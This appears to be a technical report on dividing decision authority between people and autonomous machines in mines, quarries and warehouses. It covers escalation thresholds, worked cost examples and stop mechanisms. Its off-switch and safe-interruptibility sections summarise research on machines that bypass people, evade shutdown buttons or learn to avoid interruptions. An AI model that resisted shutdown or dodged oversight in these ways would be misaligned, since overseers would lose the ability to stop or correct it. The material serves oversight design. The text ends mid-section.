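# Delegating judgment to autonomous systems in physical operations: how institutions can divide authority between people and machines

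## What is delegated, and the parts of a delegation framework

Delegating judgment to an autonomous system means authorizing a machine to make a decision that no fixed rule settled in advance. Companies and public bodies that run mines, railways, ships, factories and vehicle fleets do this when they let a machine judge whether a track is clear or how close it may pass to a worker on foot. They must then decide which of these judgments the machine may make alone, when it must refer one to a person, who or what can stop it, and what record it leaves. A *delegation framework* is an institution's written allocation of decisions between people and machines, with the conditions attached to each. It distributes *decision authority*, the right to make a decision take effect without another party's approval.

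### Following a rule and making a judgment

In one warehouse, a robot arm works behind a fence, and a switch cuts its power when someone opens the gate. The switch requires no judgment when the gate opens, because an engineer decided in advance that an open gate always means no power, whether a technician is walking in or the latch has worked loose. Outside the fence, a mobile robot comes to an aisle half blocked by a fallen carton, a situation for which nobody wrote a rule. The robot has to estimate the width of the gap and the chance that someone is crouching behind the carton, then choose whether to enter, wait or go round. Its designers gave it a goal and some limits but left this choice to the robot.

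The same distinction appears in the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. It defines autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity that may act within set boundaries. A system under prescriptive rules that permit no deviation is automated but not autonomous, because it cannot compose courses of action and choose between them.

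The two machines also fail in different ways. The gate switch fails when a part fails (a contact welds shut, for example), and engineers have long experience estimating how often that happens. The mobile robot can misjudge the aisle even when all its parts work.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds no clear division between automatic, automated and autonomous machines. A machine's place on the spectrum depends on how often it needs an operator, how well it copes with an uncertain environment and how far it can respond to the decisions its mission requires. Suppose the warehouse adds a rule that the robot must stay out of any gap narrower than 90 centimetres. Although this rule resembles the gate switch, it only moves the judgment from choice to perception, because the robot still has to estimate the gap from camera images and tell a carton from a kneeling person.

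### Four functions and the trouble with levels

For this reason it helps to break a decision into stages. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that designers can automate independently and to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. They decide how far to automate mainly by the effect on the remaining people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They put the effects on people first because they start from the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. If software has already labelled the carton "fixed obstacle" on a supervisor's screen, the supervisor still formally chooses the action, but the software's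 analysis has narrowed the options.

A driverless haul truck at an open-pit mine shows how mixed the result can be. Suppose the mine allocates the functions like this:

| Function | Driving the planned route | Stopped in front of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Truck's sensors | Truck's sensors, plus a controller looking through its cameras |
| Analysing it | Truck's software | Controller, who judges whether the object is a rock or a shadow |
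| Choosing | Truck picks its speed and line; dispatch software picks the destination | Controller, who releases the truck or sends someone out |
| Acting | Truck | Truck, once released |

The truck may also have an emergency brake that it applies by itself and that the controller cannot cancel. Its level of autonomy is then high on the haul road and low in front of the obstacle, although the machine has full control of emergency braking in both situations. Calling the truck "highly autonomous" would hide that production depends on a controller who is awake, reachable and able to tell a rock from a shadow on a video feed.

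The Defense Science Board made this argument in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), after reviewing many studies of "levels of autonomy" funded by the US Department of Defense. It concluded that the levels focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator, and that they wrongly implied a vehicle could run at one level for a whole mission, when a system can be at several levels at once. It told the department to drop levels and explicitly allocate each function to the human or the computer, phase by phase. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* describes such a division in an armed sentry robot, the Samsung SGR-1, which targets autonomously using motion detectors but does not move or fire autonomously.

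*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) extends the criticism to the engineering society SAE's scale for self-driving cars and replaces its single dimension with two, so that a design can combine high automation with high human control. The criticism can go too far, because the SAE scale records who performs the driving task and who takes over when the automation cannot continue, which is most of what matters to a car buyer. A fleet operator also needs to know who may tell a stopped vehicle to move again, and the SAE level does not show this.

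### Three modes of human involvement

For any one function, an institution can involve a person in three ways. It can require a person to approve each action beforehand. It can let the machine proceed while a supervisor, who watches one or more machines, has the right to override (cancel or replace) its decisions. Or it can let the machine act within limits that people set beforehand. Writers often call these arrangements human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

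In practice, these arrangements differ in what happens when the person does not respond. A machine that needs approval does not act, while a supervised machine goes ahead. A machine working within preset limits does not wait for a response, because people exercised their authority earlier, when they set the limits. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), a study of software agents in cars, makes the same distinctions. In the top three of its five levels, the system performs a task with the user's approval, performs it unless the user vetoes it, or simply performs it.

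Approval is the mode that takes the most human attention. If 40 robots each ask one question every ten minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds, answering them takes two hours of work per hour. Two people would have to work without a pause, and robots would queue whenever questions arrived close together. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper mostly about software agents, connects this to the older management idea of *span of control*, the number of subordinates one manager can handle. According to the paper, the right number varies with the goal and the domain, so an operator cannot simply copy another industry's ratio.

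Supervision seems to take less human effort because the person acts only when something is wrong, but it depends on that person noticing the fault, understanding it and acting before the machine's decision takes effect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, points out that an emergency button gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, access or time to use it. The survey assigns rapid hazards, such as collisions and loss of balance, to automatic protection on the machine because people react too slowly. It assigns to people the ambiguous cases, authorisations, the choice of how to recover, and high-consequence decisions that leave enough time to think.

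Preset limits are attractive because no one has to attend to them at the moment of action, but a badly drawn limit causes the same error in every machine that uses it.

### The five parts

A framework that puts these choices into practice has five parts:

- The *operating envelope*, meaning the conditions of place, weather, speed and task within which a machine may act alone (in road driving, the operational design domain), keeps the machine in situations where someone has evidence that it works.
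- The *escalation threshold*, the level of uncertainty, risk or consequence at which the machine must hand a decision to a person before acting, catches the cases inside the envelope that the machine cannot settle well enough by itself.
- The *stop mechanism*, any device, command or rule that halts the machine or takes it to a safe state (the condition with the least risk that it can reach in its situation), limits the harm when a judgment has gone wrong or nobody answers.
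- The *audit trail*, a time-stamped record of what the machine sensed and decided, who held authority and what followed, lets people reconstruct an event and correct its cause.
- The *accountable person* answers for the allocation and has the power to change it.

Each part depends on the others. An envelope is of no use if the machine checks it only at start-up, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes continuous checks during operation that can allow, restrict, deny or escalate an action. A robot that performed well in an empty workspace might have to slow down near a person, and lose its permission altogether when a safety-relevant sensor fails.

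The survey also sets out what a threshold must contain. A rule such as "Escalate when confidence falls below 90 percent" is incomplete until someone specifies which assumption the number protects, which signal measures it and how often, what response follows and by what deadline, and who has authority to resolve the matter. The deadline is easy to forget, but it connects the threshold to the stop mechanism, because the machine needs a safe action to take if the deadline passes without an answer.

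A delegation framework needs to name an accountable person even when the audit trail records everything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an audit of 63 publicly visible artifacts around AI software agents, found that action traces were much easier to inspect than where checkpoints were placed, whether the people or systems validating the work were independent, or how errors could be contested and recovered from. The audit covered only public material, so it cannot establish that the hidden controls are missing. Its argument still applies to machinery, because a record that lets investigators reconstruct an action does not by itself give anyone the authority to judge or correct it.

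There is also a case for keeping an up-to-date record of how authority is allocated. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI agents, requires a registry of what the team has delegated, with how much autonomy, for what reason and with what past performance. It treats any delegation outside the registry as a violation. The concern is that organisations under pressure to produce tend to delegate more and seldom take tasks back, so *HAIF* makes returning a task to people a routine step that carries no stigma. This is a design argument and not a measured result, but mines and railways face the same pressure.

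### Sorting decisions

An institution cannot write a separate rule for every decision, so it has to group decisions by their properties. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, and *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* lists twelve for functions in a car, including whether an action feels magical to the user. For physical operations, four properties matter most.

*Time available* comes first because, whatever the stakes, there may be too little of it for a person to decide. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 44 metres in four seconds. If a controller needs 20 seconds to read the scene, the truck has to brake before the controller can make a decision. Time is partly a design choice, though, since a slower truck gives a person time to make more of the decisions.

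*Severity* is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision could be, and *reversibility* is whether anyone can undo it. The two often go together, but not always. A needless shutdown of a production line may cost a lot of money, even though the line restarts the next morning. Drilling a hole in the wrong place is a small but permanent loss.

The last property is *how well the operator knows the machine's error rate*, as distinct from how low that rate is. Suppose a robot has entered 1,000 partly blocked aisles without a mistake. If its error rate were *p*, and the entries were independent and alike, the chance of this record would be (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance is still 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent, so the record is compatible with three errors per thousand entries. At 200 entries a day, that would average more than one error every two days. The estimate applies only under the conditions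 of the trial, with the same sensors, software and kind of aisle.

These properties make many decisions easy to assign. Choosing between two clear routes is reversible and a mistake does little harm, so the machine can make the choice even while its error rate is uncertain, and the results help to estimate that rate. Restarting a conveyor after someone may have climbed onto it could cause severe, irreversible harm but can wait, so a person should decide. The hardest decisions are urgent, severe in their consequences and poorly understood. A person can't respond in time and there are no grounds for trusting the machine, so the sensible course is to narrow the operating envelope until such decisions no longer arise. How to turn the properties into a numerical threshold is a question for decision theory.

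### Why machinery differs from office software

Most recent writing on delegation to AI is about office work, but some of it applies to physical operations. Tomašev and colleagues also want tighter authority over irreversible actions, and their examples are financial trades, deleted databases and sent emails, unlike drafts and flagged entries, which can be reversed. Physical work has irreversible actions too, but little of it can be done in draft first. The Defense Science Board distinguished autonomy "at rest", in software, from autonomy "in motion", in robots and vehicles. When a machine in motion makes an error, it is often too late to correct it by the time anyone notices. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes that an early mistake in perception or planning may become apparent only after contact, or when fewer ways to recover remain.

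In physical operations, doing nothing can also cause harm. An unsent email can wait until Monday without risk to anyone, but a robot that is balancing, bearing a load or supporting a person may do harm by stopping at once, and a ship that stops its engine near rocks still drifts. A machine waiting for approval is therefore not always safe, although requiring approval assumes that it is. In many physical settings, people need to plan for what the machine does while it waits. The right plan depends on the machine and its current task, which is why there are several kinds of stop.

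The same command can also have different physical consequences in different states of the world, so a supervisor cannot judge whether to approve "proceed" from the command alone. If the supervisor relies on a camera image several seconds old, the scene may have changed by the time they approve.

### The kinds of evidence

Each part of a delegation framework should be based on evidence, and different kinds of evidence suit different questions. An institution can use theory to work out when asking a person is worth the delay, if it has the error rates and costs. Engineering analysis helps establish whether a particular machine can reach a safe state from where it is, and how quickly. Only experiments with people can show whether supervisors notice errors and step in, though results from an hour in a simulator may not hold for a night shift. Tests of robots that ask for help measure whether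 they ask in the cases where they would otherwise have been wrong.

Operating records show how often machines stop, ask for human input and do damage in real service. They are weaker proof of safety than they look because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions, an absence of recorded harm may come from light use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck. An accident investigation can establish in detail who or what had authority in one failure, but not how common such failures are. Whether anyone can reconstruct that authority depends on the logs. Laws and published frameworks set out what an institution must or might do, but only the other evidence can show whether the arrangement works.

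## Theory: when a machine should act, ask or stop

Decision theory can be used to calculate an escalation threshold from the error rates of the machine and the person and the losses caused by errors, questions and stops. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the inputs.

### Chow's rule and the three-way choice

In 1970 Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked out when a classifier should decline to label an item, given a fixed penalty for each rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty for a rejection is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, the classifier should label an item only when it estimates that the label is more than 80 percent likely to be correct. Estimates of 88 and 96 percent lead to the same decision, so the estimates need to be accurate only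 near the threshold.

Rejecting more items lowers a classifier's error rate, but with diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains this using Chow's formulas. The classifier first rejects the items it is most likely to get wrong, so a growing share of later rejections are items it would have got right.

Chow's rule puts a price on rejection but does not cover what happens to the item afterwards. In a mine or on a railway a person takes over the decision, and that person can be wrong too. The machine can also stop without asking anyone. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's intended action is harmful, *C* the cost of that harm, *h* the chance that the person's answer is harmful, *c* the cost of asking and *S* the cost of stopping. The expected costs are then:

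- acting: *pC*
- asking: *hC* + *c*
- stopping: *S*

The machine should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Asking is better than acting when *pC* > *hC* + *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *h* + *c*/*C*. The condition includes *h* because asking transfers the risk of error to a person without removing it. If the person never erred, *h* would be zero and the condition would reduce to *p* > *c*/*C*, which is Chow's rule.

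Asking is better than stopping when *hC* + *c* is less than *S*. This condition does not depend on *p*, so a machine under this simple model has only one alternative to acting. If the condition holds, the machine asks whenever it does not act, however dangerous the action looks.

Once the loss from asking depends on how dangerous the action really is, asking becomes the best choice in a middle band between acting and stopping. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) builds such a rule for robots that take instructions in ordinary language, using Yao's three-way decision theory (accept, defer or reject). It assigns a loss of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction, 2 to asking about it and 0 to refusing it. Asking carries a loss here because a person who insists may talk the robot into executing the instruction. For a clear and harmless instruction, the losses are 0 for executing, 1 for asking and 4 for refusing.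 If these are the only two possibilities, the robot should execute when the chance that the instruction is clear and harmless exceeds 18/19 (about 95 percent), refuse when it is below 40 percent, and ask in between.

### A quarry with 40 trucks

A hypothetical quarry runs 40 driverless trucks. A truck that meets an object on the haul road can drive on, ask a controller, or stop until someone goes out to look. The operator prices the harm from wrongly driving on at $1,000,000, a question at $500 and a stop at $5,000. Controllers give a harmful answer to 2 questions in 1,000, so asking costs an average of 0.002 × 1,000,000 + 500 = $2,500, half the cost of a stop. The truck should therefore ask when the probability *p* that driving on would cause harm is above a threshold of 0.0025. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

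| Case | Cost of asking | Truck acts when *p* is below | Otherwise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $2,500 | 0.0025 | asks |
| Controllers err 10 times in 1,000 (*h* = 0.01) | $10,500 | 0.005 | stops |
| Harm costs $3,000,000 | $6,500 | 0.0017 | stops |
| Harm is a burst tyre at $50,000 | $600 | 0.012 | asks |

With the less reliable controllers, it is rational to let the truck take greater risks alone. Asking is never the best choice, which leaves acting or making a $5,000 stop. The truck therefore acts on its own judgment up to a risk of 0.005, twice the old limit.

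In the third row, no questions go to people even though harm is weighted three times as heavily, because the controllers' mistakes also count three times as much. This may surprise a safety manager who expects a heavier weight on harm to mean more questions for people.

The tyre case shows why a single confidence threshold for all obstacles would be wrong. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that a fixed probability threshold for acting is not guaranteed to be optimal unless the value of acting changes steadily with the probability and the action's other attributes stay fixed or are properly averaged over. A truck that cannot tell a rock from a person has to weigh the consequences of each possibility by its probability.

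### When the controllers are busy

How confident a robot should be before it acts without asking depends strongly on the penalty for asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a robot that has failed at a task and can either carry out the repair that matches its diagnosis or ask a person one question first. With the default penalties, the robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than about 59 percent likely to be right. Doubling the penalty for a question from 3 to 6 lowers that threshold to 24 percent, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

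In a fleet, the cost of a question depends on how many other machines are asking. Suppose each moving truck in the quarry asks 1.5 times an hour and an answer takes a minute. Forty trucks ask about 60 questions an hour, and two controllers can answer 120, so they are busy half the time. With random arrivals and exponentially distributed answer times (the standard textbook assumptions), a truck waits about 20 seconds for a free controller and is stopped for 80 seconds in all. If a stopped truck loses $300 a minute, the delay costs $400, and the controller's time adds the other $100 of the $500.

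Then a dust storm triples the rate of questions to 4.5 per moving truck per hour. Demand rises to 180 questions an hour, but capacity is only 120, so the queue at first grows by one truck a minute. Trucks in the queue send no new questions, so the queue stops growing when the trucks still moving send 120 an hour, which takes 120 / 4.5, or about 27 trucks. The other 13 are stopped at any given time. Each question now holds a truck for 6 minutes and 40 seconds, and *c* rises from $500 to $2,100.

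The threshold rises from 0.0025 to 0.0041. Under the formula, trucks in a dust storm therefore keep driving at risks they would refer to a person in clear weather. If one controller is away, about 27 trucks stand still, each question takes nearly 27 minutes, and *c* reaches $8,100. Asking then costs more than stopping, so the trucks should not ask. An operator that dislikes these results can lower the speed limit or take trucks off the road before the queue forms. The remote staff of a robotaxi fleet in San Francisco faced a similar backlog.

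A higher threshold means fewer questions, which shortens the queue and lowers *c* again, so the operator has to solve for the threshold and the waiting time together. If a truck's threshold reflects only its own wait, the truck will ask too often, because each question delays every truck behind it in the queue.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse this shared delay for software agents that all report to one person. Each agent can search for the missing information, work on other parts of its task, or ask, and the model assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, getting the answer and the delay. The best order for answering questions depends on everything else in the queue, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal. Their policy estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. On 864 synthetic cases, it came within 0.07 percent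 of the lowest possible total penalty on average, and it reduced the penalty by 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

Two of their results apply to trucks. First, if no machine can do anything useful while it waits for an answer, the person should start with the question for which each minute of delay costs the most, so a truck blocking the main ramp goes before one in a side bay. Second, a machine should be able to withdraw a question, for example when a truck's view clears while it waits. But the model assumes that every answer is correct, so it includes no penalty for answering faster but less accurately. If the controllers hurry during the storm and *h* rises above 0.0029, asking costs more than stopping, even with both of them working.

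### Calibration, and how many decisions it takes

The reasoning so far treats *p* as known. Chow also assumed full knowledge of the probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in real problems. It cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule does not perform well when the probability estimates contain significant errors.

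The threshold requires *calibration*. A machine is calibrated if, among all the decisions to which it assigns a 0.002 chance of harm, about 2 in 1,000 would do harm. Suppose a truck estimates the chance at 0.001 when the true figure is 0.004. It drives on, at an expected cost of $4,000, when a question would have cost $2,500. The estimates must also separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. A truck that gave its long-run average of 0.002 for every object would be perfectly calibrated but would never ask a question.

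Language models make this harder, because the internal probabilities of many models are unavailable. One substitute is to ask the model the same question ten times and count its answers as votes. Derner shows that the vote is often unanimous, so the gate can barely distinguish degrees of confidence. In two of the six model configurations he tested, a gate that used only the vote never executed a clear instruction. His own gate combines the vote with the model's graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. On household instructions, its average loss was 0.28 per item, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, and its loss was significantly lower in all 18 comparisons. In two new robot domains, without refitting, its loss was significantly lower in 9 of 18. The tests covered only decisions about text by three small models, with no moving robot.

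Derner also reviews evidence that telling a language model the penalties for errors does not reliably make it act on them. In one study, the stated penalties barely changed how often the models abstained. In another, they moved the abstention rate closer to the optimum but left it far off. This is a reason to weigh the penalties outside the model, in a separate rule that the operator can read and change.

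Showing with 95 percent confidence that a truck's error rate is below the quarry's threshold of 0.0025 takes about 1,200 decisions without an error (0.9975^1,200 is just under 5 percent), or about 1,900 if one error occurs. This is the same calculation used for the warehouse robot's aisles. Derner's gate executed none of 142 unsafe test instructions, but by the same arithmetic, its true rate of executing them could still be about 2 percent, eight times the quarry's limit.

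The 1,200 decisions also have to be relevant and varied. Passes along an empty road provide almost no information about objects half hidden in dust, and 1,200 encounters with the same boulder are closer to one observation than to 1,200. Calibration also degrades when conditions change. Derner cites a finding that corrections fitted in one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another.

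Another problem is that nobody sees what would have happened if the truck had acted in the cases it referred. The operator can log the truck's planned action and have someone judge it afterwards, but then that person's errors affect the estimate of *p*. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that this report covers alongside the tests of robots that ask for help, is designed instead to produce sets of candidate answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate.

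### Learning to defer

In the quarry example, the controllers have the same error rate on every question. Real controllers answer some questions better than others, and they may do badly on the same questions as the truck.

Two obstacles may be equally hard for the truck's software, with *p* = 0.02 for each, but not for a controller. A controller recognises a shadow at dusk almost at once, with *h* = 0.001. When the obstacle is a shape in thick dust, the controller sees it through the same dusty camera and does worse than the software, with *h* = 0.03. Asking costs $1,500 for the shadow and $30,500 for the shape. The truck should ask about the shadow and stop for the shape, although a rule based only on the software's confidence would treat the two alike.

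Training a machine to make this distinction is called *learning to defer*. For each case, the training data contain the machine's answer, the person's answer and the correct one. The system learns to predict when the person is likely to do enough better than the machine to justify asking. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) describes HILA, a 2026 system that trains a policy for choosing between solving a task alone and deferring to a human expert. Its reward takes cost into account, and the system keeps learning from the expert's feedback.

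Sun proposes replacing that yes-or-no choice with a sliding degree of delegation, from 0 (the agent only recommends) to 1 (it acts without review). The degree falls as the situation becomes riskier. Between 0 and 1, the system blends the agent's action with a baseline action. That may suit an investment portfolio, one of Sun's cases, but it suits vehicles badly. If the agent would steer a truck left around an obstacle and the baseline would steer it right, the average of the two sends the truck straight into the obstacle. The paper proves theorems and plans experiments but has no experimental results yet, and it takes the definition of a safe decision as given.

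For machinery, the main obstacle to learning to defer is getting the data. The operator needs a case-by-case record of the controllers' mistakes, with the right answer established independently. The record goes out of date when staff change, when the night shift gets longer, or when the machine starts sending people only the hardest cases. If longer night shifts tire the controllers, for example, a policy trained when they were rested would keep deferring to them as before.

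### The off-switch game

In the cases discussed so far, an engineer sets the rule and the machine follows it. A machine that plans for itself, choosing whatever scores best on its objective, could have a reason to avoid being stopped, because being stopped usually lowers its score.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem with one robot and one person. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good the action is.

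Suppose a robot clearing rubble estimates that its next move has a 90 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 10 percent chance of doing damage worth 50. Acting immediately has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If the robot waits, and the person knows which outcome would follow and stops the move if it would do damage, the expected value is 9. The robot gains 5 by waiting and leaving the off switch enabled. The paper's first theorem generalises this. If the person is rational, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. This is the earlier asking rule with *h* and *c* both set to zero, so any doubt is reason enough to ask.

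The second theorem allows for human error. The robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty and with how closely the person's choice follows the action's true value. It shrinks as the person becomes more likely to overrule the robot. In the rubble example, if the person answered wrongly 20 percent of the time, waiting would still be worth more than not waiting (6.2 against 4). Above an error rate of about 36 percent, the robot does better by ignoring the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

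A robot can be too uncertain as well as too certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) describes how a robot that is too certain, and knows the person to be irrational, has less incentive to accept being stopped, while one that is too uncertain defers to the person so much that it is of little use.

The result depends on the robot having a correct model, and Carey (2017) criticises this dependence in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the game.) In Carey's examples, there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has put a wrong sign into the robot's reward function. The faulty robot mistakes a disastrous action for a beneficial one and carries on regardless of the person's orders. This happens in 5 percent of all cases, with a loss of 50 each time, and no strategy available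 to the person makes the game's expected value positive. If the engineers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can get an expected value of 0.9. Even then, a faulty robot will avoid the places where the button works if it can. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". The argument seems right for machinery, where it is far easier to verify one small stop circuit than the whole model inside the planning software.

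Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relax three other assumptions: that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational and that asking has no drawback. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the robot proposes a bad action in the first. If the person replies with a shutdown command, the robot learns that the action was bad, but a good action may still be available in the other 99 rounds, so it does best by staying on. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves this case, because a shutdown command then means that nothing else is worth trying either. Control rooms can make the same distinction with separate buttons for "not that" and "shut down". If asking has a drawback, the best robot will sometimes act without asking, as the quarry's trucks do. Freedman and Gleave add that the robots in their examples tend to fail mildly, by pausing or acting cautiously, and are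 unlikely to take the action the person has just rejected.

In all these versions the person knows at least as much about the situation as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an assistant program is meant to delete files on a computer that runs either an old or a new operating system. Only the person knows which system it runs, and only the assistant knows which system its code was written for. Old code does little harm on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. If the assistant always waits for approval, the best average result is 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. A perfectly rational person is therefore better off with an assistant that sometimes does not ask.

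A truck and its controller are often in this position. The truck has a laser scan of the object, and the controller knows from the radio that a survey crew is out. Giving the controller more information does not necessarily mean the truck should defer more. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which, under the optimal arrangement, the machine defers less when the person is better informed. If the truck can pass on everything it observes, however, the controller can safely have the final say. In practice, sending the data takes bandwidth and reading it takes time, and the model includes neither.

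One response is to give obedience explicit priority instead of deriving it from the machine's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a machine five separate objectives and weights them so that no amount of task reward can outweigh two of them, deference and keeping the off switch accessible. The paper claims to bound the probability of any safety violation even when the machine has learned each objective imperfectly. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether machines that would each accept a stop on their own would still do so as a fleet.

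### Safe interruptibility

A machine that learns from experience can learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Outdoor work then yields an average reward of about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator wanted the outdoor boxes brought in first.

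Interrupting a robot can bias what it learns. One remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's behaviour rather than as an event in its surroundings. A learning method is *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, the robot learns to choose the actions that would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard method, meets this definition because it values each step by the best action available next, whatever the robot actually does, so forced actions leave no lasting bias. Sarsa, a related method, does not meet it because it uses the action that actually followed, even if a person imposed it. Designers can make Sarsa safely interruptible by changing the update to use the action the robot would have chosen.

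The proofs rest on conditions that a quarry cannot meet. The robot must be able to reach every situation from every other and must try every action an unlimited number of times, so the proofs don't cover crashes. The probability that the robot obeys the button may reach 1 only in the limit, so it must sometimes ignore the button early in training, which no one would accept in an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has specified the reward correctly, whereas Carey worries about cases where the operator has not.

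The warehouse problem can arise even in software that cannot plan to avoid being switched off. If controllers often stop trucks near a crusher because people work there, dispatch software that learns from travel times may start to send trucks by another road. Every human stop should therefore be logged as an intervention, so that engineers can treat it separately in training. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips instead is likely to introduce another bias.

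### The values of C, h and p

The formulas turn values of *C*, *h* and *p* into a decision but cannot produce the values. *C* is partly a price on injury and death, so someone has to judge what it should be and defend that judgment. Derner describes the costs in his rule as a preference, not an estimate, and repeats his analysis with ten other sets of costs. An operator can also test different costs. With the quarry's other numbers held fixed, asking is worthwhile if *C* is below $2,250,000, and above that the trucks should stop instead. The managers therefore only have to agree on whether *C* is above or below that figure.

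The same exercise for *h* gives a limit of 0.0045, but evidence on *h* is hard to get. Two harmful answers in 1,000 would match the quarry's assumed rate of 0.002, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.006, which is above the limit and would make asking a mistake. Error rates also change with workload and fatigue, so the operator needs figures measured on people doing similar work. Experiments with supervisors are meant to provide them.

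The machine itself supplies *p*, so an escalation threshold works only if the machine is right about when it is likely to be wrong. Where no one has grounds to believe that, an institution can use what Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call a checkpoint. The machine pauses for human review at a fixed step, regardless of its confidence. In the quarry, a controller could have to approve every entry to the crusher area, but this would add questions to the queue, including many that the trucks could have settled alone.

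## Engineering analysis: how a machine is brought to a safe state

The decision rules above assign a loss to stopping and assume that the stop works. Engineers have to find out how far the machine travels before it comes to rest, how often the stop fails, and whether standing still is safe. They can calculate much of this before the machine enters service.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the motors' power supply.

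| Category | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and brakes or friction stop the machine | Wears the brakes; a raised load may fall |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then power goes off | Relies on the drive electronics while braking |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control, and power stays on | The machine can still move if its controller fails |

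DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide by the German statutory accident insurers based on the robot standards of the time, explains the choice between category 0 and category 1 stops. After a category 0 stop, the stopping distance depends on how hot, worn and dirty the brakes are. A category 1 stop spares the brakes, but the electronics that then do the braking are normally unsuited to safety functions. If they fail during the stop, the robot arm may coast or even accelerate. A separate safety timer therefore cuts the power after a set period, and newer controllers also check that the speed is falling as expected.

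An emergency stop lets a person halt a machine when they see a danger that other safeguards have missed. According to *Stop Categories*, an explainer on a blog platform, ISO 13850 (the standard for emergency stops) allows only categories 0 and 1 for this purpose. A since-replaced edition of the standard (ISO, 1996) also required the emergency stop to override every other function in every operating mode.

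A light curtain or laser scanner triggers a protective stop automatically when someone comes too close, perhaps dozens of times in a shift. Category 2 is acceptable here if a safety-rated function checks that the machine is standing still. On its robot arms, Universal Robots uses category 1 for the emergency stop and category 2 for the protective stop so that work can resume quickly. *Safety manual for robot*, from the manufacturer ABB, describes the emergency stop as a complement to safeguards, not a substitute for them. Listing an emergency stop button as the protection against collisions in a delegation framework therefore confuses the two kinds of stop.

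### When the person or the signal disappears

A dead-man device stops the machine when a person stops doing something, so it works even if that person faints or runs away. A technician who programs a robot from inside its fence holds a three-position enabling switch, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. The robot stops if the technician lets go or clenches their hand in panic. The switch only permits movement, and a separate control starts it. Holding the switch does not ensure that the technician is watching the robot.

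A timeout is the counterpart for a remote supervisor. The control room sends a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, and the machine goes to a safe state if several in a row fail to arrive. Suppose a robot is sent ten heartbeats a second over a link that loses 1 percent of them at random. If it stops after two consecutive losses, it will stop needlessly about 3.6 times an hour. If it stops after three, that falls to about once every 28 hours, but the robot drives for another 0.1 seconds without contact. Real radio links lose messages in bursts, for example when a robot passes behind a steel rack, so the operator has to measure the gaps on site.

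When a machine loses a communication link, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends withdrawing the permissions that depended on that link while keeping the machine's own balance, load support and braking functions working.

### Stopping distance and the remote button

A machine travels at full speed during its reaction time and only then starts to slow. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

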